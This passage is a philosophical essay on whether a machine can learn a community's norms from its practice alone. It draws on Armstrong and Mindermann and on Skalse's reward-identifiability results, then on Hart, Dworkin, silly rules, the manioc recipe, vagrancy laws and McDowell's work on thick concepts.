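Scientists often deal with underdetermination by preferring simpler hypotheses. The philosopher David Lewis defended a related answer to Kripke. He held that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition joins two different instructions. Kripke's objection to simplicity was that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from their past behaviour. But a newcomer studying other people does have to infer what they mean, so the objection does not apply in that case.

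But what counts as simple depends on the language one starts with. If "bleen" means blue before the specified time and green afterwards, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as grue before that time and bleen afterwards. Goodman proposed instead that we favour the more entrenched predicates, those that people have used more often in past predictions. (This is not entrenchment in Schauer's sense.) Goodman's test favours "green", but it relies on the history of human language, which is also outside the record of emeralds.

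Either test would exclude the library that wants silence until the end of next year, but neither clearly settles the case of the headphones. "Keep the room silent" and "keep readers undisturbed" both use ordinary words. The first is a little shorter, while the second might also help explain other library rules, such as a ban on hot food.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann gave a more general argument against relying on simplicity. They describe a person by a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. The learner has to find a pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy, so that p(R) = π.

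Without further assumptions, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner might ignore what the person wants and produce that policy regardless. The learner also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss, compared with the best it could have done, at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether preferring simpler pairs would help. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any reasonable programming language, some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows π; in another, the person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and does it. Describing either pair takes only a few lines added to a program that produces π. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does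 not exclude these pairs.

Reversing both the purpose and the competence in an explanation also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. Staff who want quiet and pursue it competently will behave exactly like staff who want noise and always choose the worst way of getting it. The reversed explanation is only slightly more complex, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, but this is less certain. They point out that a sensible explanation has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. But a very complicated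 explanation can still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. Laws of physics imply more than the observations they explain, and we do not conclude that preferring simple laws must mislead physicists. The reversed explanation is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

The result applies to norms more narrowly than the paper's title might suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. A learner who knew how a community would rule in every situation could follow its norms without knowing what they were for. So the result does not rule out a machine predicting rulings, but it matters when a machine has to separate a community's norms from its mistakes, or decide whether a norm needs revising, which is part of what Zhi-Xuan calls enlightened compliance.

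Evidence about how people reach their decisions can help distinguish between purposes that fit the same practice. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want his money and have concluded that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better still. She makes the same bet in both cases but reasons differently. A learner that could see her reasoning might be able to tell which she wants, if it understood what the steps stood for.

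### What researchers have shown since

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) later made the limits more precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They found that several reward functions can fit the same data even when the data are unlimited. They also explain that this is harmless when every reward function that fits would lead to the same result in the intended use, because the learner then does not need to choose between them. The newcomer's uncertainty about silence was harmless in this sense until the headphones arrived.

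*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes a theorem about what happens when conditions change. In the paper's models, a reward function scores each combination of a situation, an action and what happens next. Behaviour can reveal at most an action's average score across its possible results. A result that never follows the action can therefore have any score without affecting what anyone does.

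Before the headphones arrived, every call in a full room disturbed somebody. The staff would have behaved the same whether they thought a call that disturbed nobody was as bad as any other or perfectly acceptable. The headphones make such a call possible, so the missing score for it now matters.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all three standard models of how behaviour relates to goals. If the consequences of actions change, a reward function learned beforehand may lead to the wrong actions. Even if the change is slight and affects a single situation, some of the reward functions that fit the earlier behaviour are as far apart under the new conditions as the paper's measure allows.

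The theorem concerns the worst case across every mathematically possible reward function, including ones as strange as quus. It does not show how often a learner with sensible expectations would go wrong. But the problem also occurs in practice. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers encountered the problem when they moved a learned reward function to a new environment.

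Skalse and colleagues note that other researchers have reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. For a norm, that would mean studying how a community applies it in varied conditions, such as full rooms and empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that variety may not be enough when people make systematic mistakes. A norm-following machine could also leave the choice of purpose open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about predicting AI systems, examines what range of actions is possible given everything an observer does not know. The machine could similarly work out which actions all the remaining purposes permit, and consult someone when those purposes conflict.

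Simplicity is still not sufficient, and researchers disagree about how much more a learner needs. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which the learner needs only a few extra assumptions, which people could supply by labelling some examples. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a reason for caution. People can communicate only some of their values, so a machine has to predict the rest. This would be fairly easy if all human values followed from a simple principle, but they seem to be messy and to depend heavily on context.

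### Whether a prior about purposes is a set of values

Because people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share priors that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these priors "normative assumptions". A newcomer with a human-like prior would take seriously the possibility that the purpose is to leave readers undisturbed, and would give almost no weight to the possibility that the community wants noise and pursues it incompetently. Does a learner with such a prior have separate values?

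A prior over purposes arguably amounts to a set of values. It ranks possible purposes largely by how much sense they make as things to want. Most people find it easier to believe that a library requires quiet for its readers' sake than for the sake of silence itself, probably because they care about people and not about silent rooms. The prior can also affect behavior as a value would. When two purposes fit the record equally well, a learner that thinks the rule is more likely meant to protect readers will let someone take a call that disturbs no one, just as a learner that cared about readers would. If designers choose the prior, they decide how such cases turn out, which looks very much like giving the machine values.

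On the other side, a prior is an expectation about what other people want, and a learner can hold it without wanting the same things, as Moore's anthropologist does. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that mutual understanding between people and AI systems depends on a shared conceptual structure, and a prior about purposes might be part of that structure. It would help a machine recognise what people are likely to mean, much as something in a language model leads it to plus and not quus, a preference nobody would call a value. A machine could also learn this prior from the way many other communities apply many other norms, without a designer choosing it.

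The two answers suggest a test. Suppose the staff consider the headphones carefully and rule that readers still may not take calls. A learner with only a prior should now think it more likely that the purpose is a silent room, and should not object to the ruling. A learner that valued undisturbed readers could make the same predictions about the staff from then on, but would still think the ruling pointless. This difference seems a good reason to classify a correctable prior as a belief about values rather than a value, although stating the prior may require evaluative language.

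On that classification, a learner can satisfy reading (b), because it makes no value judgements of its own. It can also satisfy reading (a) if its prior comes from a broad human record and not from a designer's list. It can't satisfy reading (c), because the prior is about what people consider worth having. But none of these learners relies on a single community's practice alone, because the prior came from elsewhere. The test also requires a ruling from the staff. Until they give one, a learner that merely expects them to care about readers and a learner that cares about readers itself will both let the call go ahead.

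## When members dispute the purpose, or the norm has none

A learner with a correctable prior can wait for the library staff to rule on the headphones and accept their ruling, but the staff may not agree on one. If half of them want a silent room and the other half want undisturbed readers, the learner can know everything about the practice and still find two purposes. Or the ban may be a leftover that nobody has a reason for. The reply that practice already contains the purpose assumes there is one purpose to find.

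### Hats in church

Hart held that a community has a social rule when most members behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard. Dworkin's *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (1972) illustrates this view with a group of churchgoers. Each man removes his hat before entering, cites "the rule" when someone asks why, and criticises anyone who forgets. On Hart's account, these facts are enough to give the men a duty.

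Dworkin first argued that Hart's account cannot cover every duty. People who believe that lying is wrong would go on believing it even if most others lied. They agree, but their agreement is not their reason for the belief. Dworkin called this concurrent morality. The churchgoers, by contrast, think that nobody would have to remove his hat if it were not the custom. Dworkin called this conventional morality, and thought that Hart's account could at best explain duties of this kind.

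He then argued that it fails even there. Suppose the churchgoers are split over whether baby boys may wear bonnets in church. Common practice covers grown men, even a red-headed man in a community that has never had one, because everyone knows what they would say about him. But there is no common practice about babies. Dworkin thought Hart could not call the rule uncertain on this point either, because if behaviour makes the rule, it can be uncertain only while some fact about behaviour is unknown, and here we know that the members disagree. So on Hart's account there is no rule about babies, yet each side believes it is right about what parents must do.

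Dworkin rejected the idea that the shared rule is a form of words, such as "men must take off their hats in church", and that members dispute only whether "men" includes babies. The same people might have got used to saying that only women may cover their heads in church, and they would then have argued about different words although the practice was the same. He also rejected the idea that common practice at least fixes a minimum duty, because people generally accept that a pointless practice imposes no duty, even if they disagree about which practices are pointless. For example, someone who found men's formal courtesies to women insulting would deny that women had a right to them, whatever most people thought.

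On Dworkin's own view, the practice helps to justify a duty but does not constitute it. Once men customarily remove their hats in church, keeping one on gives offence and disappoints expectations, and these are good reasons to take it off. A duty that rests on such reasons can be broader or narrower than the practice. Churchgoers may therefore disagree about the norm's scope because they disagree about its purpose. Some may think that parents can show disrespect through their child, so a baby's bonnet must come off, while others may think that a baby's clothes cannot insult anyone.

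Here more evidence would only confirm that the community is divided, whereas in the reading room the purpose was underdetermined but a lucky observation might have settled it.

### Sharing a norm while disputing its reach

Endicott (2001), in *Are there any Rules?*, thinks Dworkin was wrong to conclude that a social rule cannot be controversial. On Endicott's view, a community has a social rule when it uses a regularity in its behaviour as a guide. For example, churchgoers all use the regularity of men removing their hats as a guide, but reasonable members can disagree about whether babies are similar enough to the men for it to give parents a reason to remove a baby's bonnet. A rule can therefore require something that not everyone says it requires.

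Endicott applies this to *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him a farm, because he was afraid the old man would change his will. The will was formally valid, but the court refused to let Elmer have the farm. In Endicott's simplified account, Judge Earl and Judge Gray both knew that New York courts had long had a power to stop people from relying on certain legal rights when conscience forbade it, and that courts had not recently used this power against a statute. Earl thought the power extended to the law of wills, and Gray disagreed. Knowing more about past practice would not have settled the matter, but it would be strange to say that the two judges shared no practice, since they agreed about most ordinary cases.

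Shapiro (2007), in *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*, describes a similar defence by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, which Hart later adopted. Judges may all accept a rule that tells them to consult moral principles and disagree only about which principles those are. But Shapiro points out that this does not explain disputes about how to interpret the law. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), conservation groups tried to stop a nearly finished $100 million dam because it threatened the snail darter, a three-inch fish. Chief Justice Burger would follow a statute's plain meaning to an absurd result unless compelling evidence showed that Congress had not intended it. Justice Powell would avoid the absurd result unless compelling evidence showed that Congress had intended it. They agreed on the facts and the statute's validity, so a learner would find two incompatible methods of interpretation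 in a single decision.

*In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) answers a different objection to Hart, which the philosopher G. J. Warnock raised with an example from cricket. In the baseball version, fielders move closer to the batter when a weak player is at bat, and people criticise a fielder who does not. This seems to meet Hart's conditions, although no rule of baseball requires it. Kaplan replies that there is a rule, but it is a rule of popular defensive strategy. It summarises what people believe fielders have independent reason to do, so it can be mistaken. The rule that a batter is out after three strikes does not summarise anything, and nobody could discover that batters ought to have left after two.

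Kaplan's distinction helps to separate disputes that outside facts can settle from those they cannot, though he does not discuss the bonnets. Another of his examples is the popular rule that people should drink eight glasses of water a day. The rule's professed aim is health, and he says that a person with a normal diet and other drinks can be healthy without drinking any of those glasses. Members who disagreed about this rule could ask a doctor, but the churchgoers have no comparable expert to tell them whether a bonnet is disrespectful.

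Endicott's answer convincingly defends the idea that a divided community can share a norm. It gives less support to the claim that a learner can do without separate values, because he accepts that applying a rule often takes controversial, evaluative reasoning. A learner could record that the churchgoers share a norm and what each group thinks it is for. But to say which group is right about the bonnet, the learner would have to judge which similarities between babies and men matter.

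Often a machine would not have to decide which group is right. One group thinks the bonnet must come off, and the other thinks it may stay on or come off. A machine carrying the baby into church could therefore remove the bonnet without breaking either group's version of the norm. A machine working as an usher would have a harder time, because it would have to decide whether to correct a parent who left the bonnet on.

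### Fit and justification

Dworkin proposed a method for such disputes in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined a community in which courtesy requires peasants to take off their hats to nobles. At first, people follow the rule without asking why. Then they begin to assume that courtesy has a purpose, such as showing respect, and that what it requires depends on this purpose. They argue about who deserves respect and how to show it, and the practice changes as people act on their conclusions.

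Dworkin's interpreter looks for a purpose that fits the practice and justifies it. In Shapiro's explanation, a purpose fits to the extent that it recommends that the practice exist or have the features it has, and it justifies the practice to the extent that it is worth pursuing. A proposed purpose must fit well enough to count as an interpretation of this practice rather than an invention of another one. Among the purposes that fit well enough, the interpreter chooses the one that shows the practice in its best light.

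Suppose, to extend Dworkin's example, that the peasants have taken off their hats to nobles for generations and have recently begun to do so for a midwife and a schoolteacher. Mockery fits the practice badly, since they punish children who giggle. They may be honouring high birth, in which case taking off their hats to the midwife is a mistake, or service to the village, in which case taking them off to idle nobles is a mistake. Assume that both interpretations fit well enough. A noble who fled during a plague now comes home. The peasants should take off their hats to him if courtesy honours birth, but not if it honours service. To choose, Dworkin's interpreter has to ask whether birth or service is more worth honouring, which is plainly a value judgement.

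According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law*, interpretivist theories hold that legal requirements depend on evaluative facts as well as on what institutions have done. The encyclopedia's *Legal Interpretivism* adds that moral principles explain why past decisions have the legal effect they do. If the same is true of courtesy, an interpreter needs values to decide how much a long history of bowing to idle nobles should count, and therefore how many past cases she may dismiss as mistakes. Her values would then partly determine whether an interpretation fits the practice, as well as break ties between interpretations that do.

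An interpreter who follows Dworkin's method cannot satisfy reading (b), under which the learner makes no value judgements of its own. Defenders of norm-following AI could propose instead that the learner choose the purpose that shows the practice in the best light by the community's standards, whatever the learner thinks of those standards.

### Whether the community can supply the values

Michael Walzer gave this idea some support in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). He argued that social critics usually find their standards in the society they criticise. One of his examples is the prophet Amos, who condemned the rich of Israel for oppressing the poor and appealed to a covenant that the rich themselves claimed to honour. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that common sense can criticise itself. People can use some of their shared evaluative ideas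 to test others, so they can find fault with part of what they believe without setting all of it aside.

A learner in the peasants' village could work in the same way. If the villagers shame idlers and tell their children stories about lords who opened their granaries in a famine, the wider practice supports service as the purpose of courtesy. This learner has an advantage over one that just copies the majority, because it could conclude, without an outside value, that most villagers are currently wrong about the returning noble.

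But the villagers may also teach children to honour their ancestors and let sons inherit their fathers' trades, which supports birth. The learner then has to decide which of the community's values bear on courtesy and how much weight each deserves, so the disagreement about bonnets becomes a disagreement about the values that were supposed to settle it. Dworkin made a similar objection in his 1983 review of Walzer's earlier book *Spheres of Justice*. He argued that a society that disagrees about how to distribute something like medical care has no shared understanding of the matter to appeal to.

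Shapiro suggests a way to avoid this problem in law. He accepts that disputes about interpretation depend on a legal system's purpose, but he treats that purpose as a social fact. The interpreter looks for the goals that best explain why the system's designers built it as they did, whether or not those goals are good. Shapiro's main reason is that people set up authorities to settle contested questions, and an interpreter who asks what would best justify the system reopens the questions its designers settled. Shapiro's method could satisfy reading (b), since explaining why people made something does not require approving of it.

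However, nobody designed most social norms. Shapiro says in a footnote that where part of a legal system grew out of custom, there may be no ideology behind it and so no way to resolve a dispute about how to interpret it. If officials later adopt a theory of the custom and develop the custom accordingly, they count as its designers. Nobody has done this for the norm about hats in church. Shapiro's method therefore works best for statutes and constitutions, which usually come with more explanation than customs do.

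He also points out that, for norms of every kind, a thin agreement can rule out wrong answers without picking out a single right one. The village's record rules out mockery but does not settle the choice between birth and service. A learner could leave that choice open and consult someone when the two conflict, and it can recognise that the village is divided without having values of its own. But it has then learned only what various members take the purpose to be, which is less than the reply claimed.

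### Silly rules

Some norms may have no purpose to dispute. Endicott mentions the custom of lawyers wearing wigs, which he thinks has no point except to dramatise a distinction between people. Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Hadfield studied such customs in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They call a rule silly if a group enforces it even though it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare.

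They argue that silly rules help members learn whether their group still enforces its rules. A rule against theft protects people only if others enforce it, but thefts may be so rare that members seldom see whether anyone still does. Breaches of manners or dress do less harm and happen more often, so members can learn from how bystanders react to them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a member thinks enforcement is equally likely to be sound or to have decayed. Bystanders punish 90% of breaches if it is sound and 30% if it has decayed. Each punished breach therefore multiplies the odds that enforcement is sound by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. One punished theft raises her probability from 50% to 75%, and three punished breaches of manners then raise it to about 99%. Each unpunished breach multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh. If she had first seen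 two unpunished breaches instead, her probability would have fallen from 50% to 2%. The calculation assumes that people who overlook bad manners would also overlook theft, which is often doubtful.

In the researchers' simulations, silly rules made groups both more robust and more adaptable when something shook members' confidence in enforcement. *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2020 talk by Hadfield, phrases the members' question as "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?" Members with more evidence could carry on when their doubts were unfounded and change course when they were justified.

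Raphael Köster and colleagues, including Hadfield and Leibo, tested a related idea with learning agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). The agents gathered berries in a simulated world and learned by trial and error which actions brought rewards. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry.

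The researchers compared a world without taboos, one with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and one that also had a taboo on a harmless berry. Eating a taboo berry left a visible mark. Agents gained reward for punishing a marked agent and lost some for punishing an unmarked one. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry improved the group's returns further. It gave agents more practice at punishing, and agents learned to comply once others had learned to enforce.

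The experiment shows how a pointless rule can help beginners learn to enforce and obey a useful one. It does not explain why anyone punishes, because the researchers built in a reward for punishing. It also does not show that human groups keep silly rules for this reason, since a rule may benefit a group but survive through habit or because priests insist on it.

Even if silly rules survive because they help members keep track of enforcement, this effect is a purpose only in the sense that it sustains the rules, and it gives almost no guidance in new cases. For example, it doesn't settle whether a lawyer must wear a wig at a hearing held by video. Members could learn about enforcement from either answer, as long as they knew which one their group had adopted.

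Suppose a learner decides that lawyers wear wigs to conceal their identities. It might tell a famous lawyer not to wear one, because everybody already knows who she is, and ask an anonymous witness to put one on. Both would be mistakes, because people enforce the norm on famous lawyers and don't apply it to witnesses. A learner that found no purpose and ignored the norm would also make a mistake, because other people might see it without a wig and think the court's rules were weakening. It would do better to copy the custom closely, and to look for a ruling or a close precedent when the norm's wording doesn't settle a case.

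Silly rules are hard to identify. According to the institute's account, rules often have religious or other symbolic significance. The account also includes Hadfield's example of face masks. In 2019, people in her society did not ordinarily wear them in public, and doing so would have broken an unspoken rule, but by the time of her talk masks served an obvious purpose. The church's rule about hats might look silly to a visitor who counted only colds and injuries. Wearing a hat there causes real offence, but only because of the rule. Whether that offence counts as harm depends on what one includes in welfare.

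### Norms whose users do not know what they achieve

A very important norm can also look pointless. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

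Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough poison could remain to damage people's health over many years. A woman who skipped the other steps would save a lot of work and probably see nothing go wrong. The full method protects even people who have never heard of cyanide. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem there. A recipe is a norm in the sense used here only where others disapprove of shortcuts, but such disapproval would help preserve steps whose benefit nobody can see.

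Maxime Derex and colleagues reproduced this gap between practice and understanding in a 2019 laboratory experiment. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds.

The wheels became faster along the chains, but participants at the end of a chain were no better than those at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In other chains, people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. These theories were usually incomplete, and people who inherited one tended to explore only the factor it mentioned. The experiment shows that a practice can improve without its users understanding why, and that the explanations they hand down can narrow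 what their successors try. However, it studied a wheel rather than a norm, and nobody punished a bad arrangement.

A learner that studied the manioc recipe might well infer that its purpose was to remove the bitter taste. That would fit much of what the learner saw, but the learner would then approve of only boiling the manioc. Someone who copied the recipe would be safer. So if the critics think that following a norm well always requires knowing its purpose, they are wrong about familiar cases.

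They are more convincing about new cases. A machine that grates and presses the roots in ten minutes might leave too little time for the poison to escape, and the recipe doesn't show whether the long wait matters. Sweet varieties contain much less poison, so the full treatment may waste days of work. The learner needs chemistry to decide either case, and the practice doesn't supply it. As with the rule that let landowners pump oil from under their neighbours, the learner lacks a fact, not a value.

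An unexplained safety measure may look just like a silly rule to someone who sees only the practice. People insist on both and may say of both only that this is how things are done. A cautious learner would compare the harm each mistake could do. Keeping a useless step wastes an afternoon, while dropping a necessary one may poison a family, so the learner should keep the step until it has evidence from outside the practice. This comparison relies on a judgement about which harm is worse, though hardly any community would dispute that judgement.

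### Purposes that members would disown

Sometimes the members' account of a norm's purpose is clear, but enforcement serves another end. Vagrancy laws in the United States are an example. An ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, made it a crime to be a vagabond or a "common night walker", or to wander about without a lawful purpose. One night the police arrested two white women and two Black men who were driving to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto". The officers denied that the mix of races in the car had influenced them. They said the car had stopped near a used-car lot that burglars had broken into several times, though there was no evidence of a break-in that night.

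In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, holding that it did not give people fair notice of what it prohibited and left the police almost free to choose whom to arrest. The Court did not have to decide what had motivated these officers.

Suppose a learner had years of arrest records from such a city, showing that police regularly arrested Black people who walked about at night and ignored white people who did the same. The people whom police ignored would be the best evidence, as the silent photographer was in the reading room, and would count heavily against the view that enforcement was meant to prevent burglary. Officials might reject the obvious alternative purpose, some of them sincerely.

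A machine that sent out patrols could follow the norm's sustaining effect, its professed aim or its best justification. If it followed the effect that arrests had, it would predict the officers' behaviour well and extend the discrimination to new cases, perhaps more consistently than they did. If it followed the professed aim, it would send a patrol only when there was some sign of a burglary. It would then depart from much of the practice, and officers might object, but it could quote their own explanations back to them, as Amos did with the rich of Israel. If it looked for the best justification, it might find no good reason to arrest people for wandering about, and Dworkin would then allow it to conclude that such a norm imposes no duty.

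The professed aim seems the best default of the three. A learner can find it without deciding which aims are good, and members can hardly complain when a machine takes them at their word. The learner should still work out the sustaining effect, to recognise when enforcement has departed from the aim. The practice contains evidence of both, so choosing between them takes a further judgement. Defenders could answer that most communities condemn hypocrisy, so the preference for professed aims is itself part of the wider practice, which is plausible for Jacksonville.

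It doesn't work where the professed aim is itself unjust. Mississippi's vagrancy law of 1865 openly singled out formerly enslaved people by race, and courts could hire out those who did not pay the fine. Shapiro's interpreter would attribute the purpose of controlling them to the law and could then ask separately whether anyone ought to obey it. A learner that makes no value judgements of its own can only consult other people's answers to that second question. The freed people condemned the law, and in 1866 Congress passed a civil rights act directed against such laws. A learner that treated only the state's white officials as the community would have missed both the condemnation and the act.

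## Whether one must share a community's values to follow its norms

A learner that consults other people has to understand the words they answer in. People often condemn a law or a neighbour's behaviour as cruel, rude or selfish, and they phrase many of their norms in the same words. The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and parents tell children not to be rude to guests. Philosophers call the concepts behind these words thick because they both describe and evaluate conduct. "Wrong" expresses a thin concept, since it condemns an act without describing much else about it. Calling an act selfish condemns it too, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, not every bad act is selfish. The person must also have put herself ahead of others.

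In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that nobody can master an evaluative word without understanding what its users admire or condemn. If he is right, a learner needs more than a list of a community's rulings, and critics of norm-following AI can say that the missing part is the community's values.

### What cruel acts have in common

Suppose a care home forbids its staff to be cruel to residents, and a machine has learned the rule from past cases in which managers disciplined carers for slapping a resident, withholding food and mocking a man who could not dress himself. A resident with dementia asks every evening where her husband is, because she forgets that he died years ago. Most people would think it cruel to tell her each time that he is dead. On the surface, though, telling her is an honest answer to a question, which the home encourages, and has little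 in common with slapping someone.

Applied to a norm of this kind, McDowell's argument runs as follows:

1. The acts that a community calls cruel share no feature that anyone could describe without relying on the evaluation.
2. To predict whether members will call a new act cruel, a learner has to find a relevant similarity between it and earlier cases.
3. So a learner that recognises only non-evaluative similarities cannot reliably predict how members will use the word in new cases.
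4. So nobody can continue the practice from its descriptive surface alone.

Philosophers call premise 1 the shapelessness thesis. Two examples from Hilary Putnam support it. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they were not normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Cruelty therefore cannot be described simply as "causing severe pain". One can keep adjusting the description, but it is hard to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without relying on an understanding of cruelty.

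McDowell himself supports step 3 more directly. He asks us to imagine a fairly close-knit moral community and an outsider who does not share its outlook, and finds it implausible that the outsider could predict how members will apply their word for a virtue. He relies on what seems plausible and offers no evidence about how well real outsiders make such predictions. Defenders of his conclusion, such as Roberts (2011) in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, use shapelessness to explain why the outsider would fail.

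His target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, describes non-cognitivists as holding that thick concepts have a "descriptive shape" that people can learn without the evaluation. If "cruel" were a neutral description with disapproval added, one could drop the disapproval and still pick out the same acts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must believe. That may be so, but the machine in the care home has the same problem whichever side is right.

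McDowell also held that no set of rules can capture a moral outlook. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, explain that this seems odd because rational people act consistently, and it is natural to think that acting consistently means following a general rule. McDowell credited Wittgenstein with exposing this thought as a prejudice. If McDowell was right, designers cannot write down a community's values as a complete set of rules. This helps the defenders of norm-following AI, because it is a reason to have machines learn from practice.

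Philippa Foot claimed in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If she is right, a learner could identify rudeness by looking for offence and disrespect, without thinking either of them bad. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, anyone who agrees that a dance is an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd, and therefore bad in some way. Many people who reject the sexual morality behind the word would refuse. Foot's definition is also of limited use to a learner because detecting disrespect requires knowing what the community counts as respect. For example, it may be disrespectful for a man to wear a hat inside a church but not in the street outside.

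### The sympathetic outsider

McDowell thought an outsider could predict how a community's members would use a word without joining the community or sharing its members' admiration. He denied only that the outsider could do so "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration".

Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), described a sympathetic outside observer who imaginatively enters a community's outlook. He can predict how members will use a thick concept and even join their discussions about it, but he never adopts it as his own. For example, a visitor who rejects a village's ideas about sexual modesty might learn exactly which dances the villagers will call lewd, but she would call them lewd herself only in inverted commas.

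Williams also imagined a "hypertraditional" society, whose members use thick concepts without stepping back to ask whether they should. He thought that when people do step back, they often unsettle or replace those concepts. So the observer may understand perfectly what the villagers mean by "lewd" and still not know whether they will keep the word after a strange new case makes them think about it.

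### Whether there has to be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reject premise 1. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that anyone who does this correctly must be tracking some pattern in the examples. They also point out how much descriptive information affects moral judgement. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we think she did wrong, but we change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we judge again that she did wrong.

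A learner can track a pattern without being able to state it, just as most people can recognise a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. So philosophers' failure to define cruelty is weak evidence that cruel acts have no non-evaluative pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with water. "Water" does not mean "H₂O", and chemists had to discover that water is H₂O. Likewise, a non-evaluative description might fit all and only cruel acts without being part of what "cruel" means. A machine might find such a pattern even if no person ever had.

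McDowell can reply that cruel acts do have something in common, their cruelty, and that only someone who grasps the outlook can see it. He accepts that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. This guarantees that cruel acts have some non-moral description, but it could be an endless list of unrelated cases, which would be useless to someone learning from a few dozen examples. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, also defends the shapelessness thesis to a limited extent. He finds Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument uncompelling and thinks there is some good reason to believe the thesis.

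A learner may not need a pattern that covers every cruel act. Gilbert Harman's *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005) discusses transductive inference, in which a learner judges a new case directly from known ones, without first forming a general rule. Results in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, show that this can work better than finding a rule and applying it. Harman considers it a difficult empirical question whether people reason this way about morality. The new act must still resemble some of the earlier ones, and the learner needs a way to measure that resemblance. A measure that ignored grief would group the answer about the dead husband with all the other honest answers.

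Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that learning would be a mystery if there were no regularity to learn. But their argument doesn't show that a learner with no idea of what people care about could find the regularity. As with "green" and "grue", how easy a pattern is to learn depends on the concepts one starts with. A learner that already groups situations by who gets hurt, and why, will learn to recognize cruelty much more easily than one that groups them by the movements people make.

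*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* notes that part of the debate over moral principles has taken an empirical turn, with implications for AI research. If a language model called new acts cruel in just the cases where people would, this would show that human writing about cruelty contains a pattern that a machine can learn. But the model would not have learned that pattern from descriptions of the acts alone, because the writing is also full of condemnation, sympathy and explanation.

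A stricter experiment would train a network only on neutral descriptions of acts, each with the community's verdict. But whoever wrote the descriptions would still have chosen which details to include. People do not usually mention the temperature inside a parked car with a dog in it unless they think it matters to the dog. And if the network succeeded, it might have done so by learning to represent what people mind, which is close to what McDowell thought an outsider had to do.

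### Taking thick concepts apart

McDowell assumed that separating the description in "cruel" from the evaluation requires a description that settles exactly which acts are cruel. In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) agree that his argument works against analyses that rely on such a description. They propose two other kinds of analysis that combine description with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong".

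In one kind, the description only narrows the field. Elstein and Hurka analyse "distributively just" roughly as follows:

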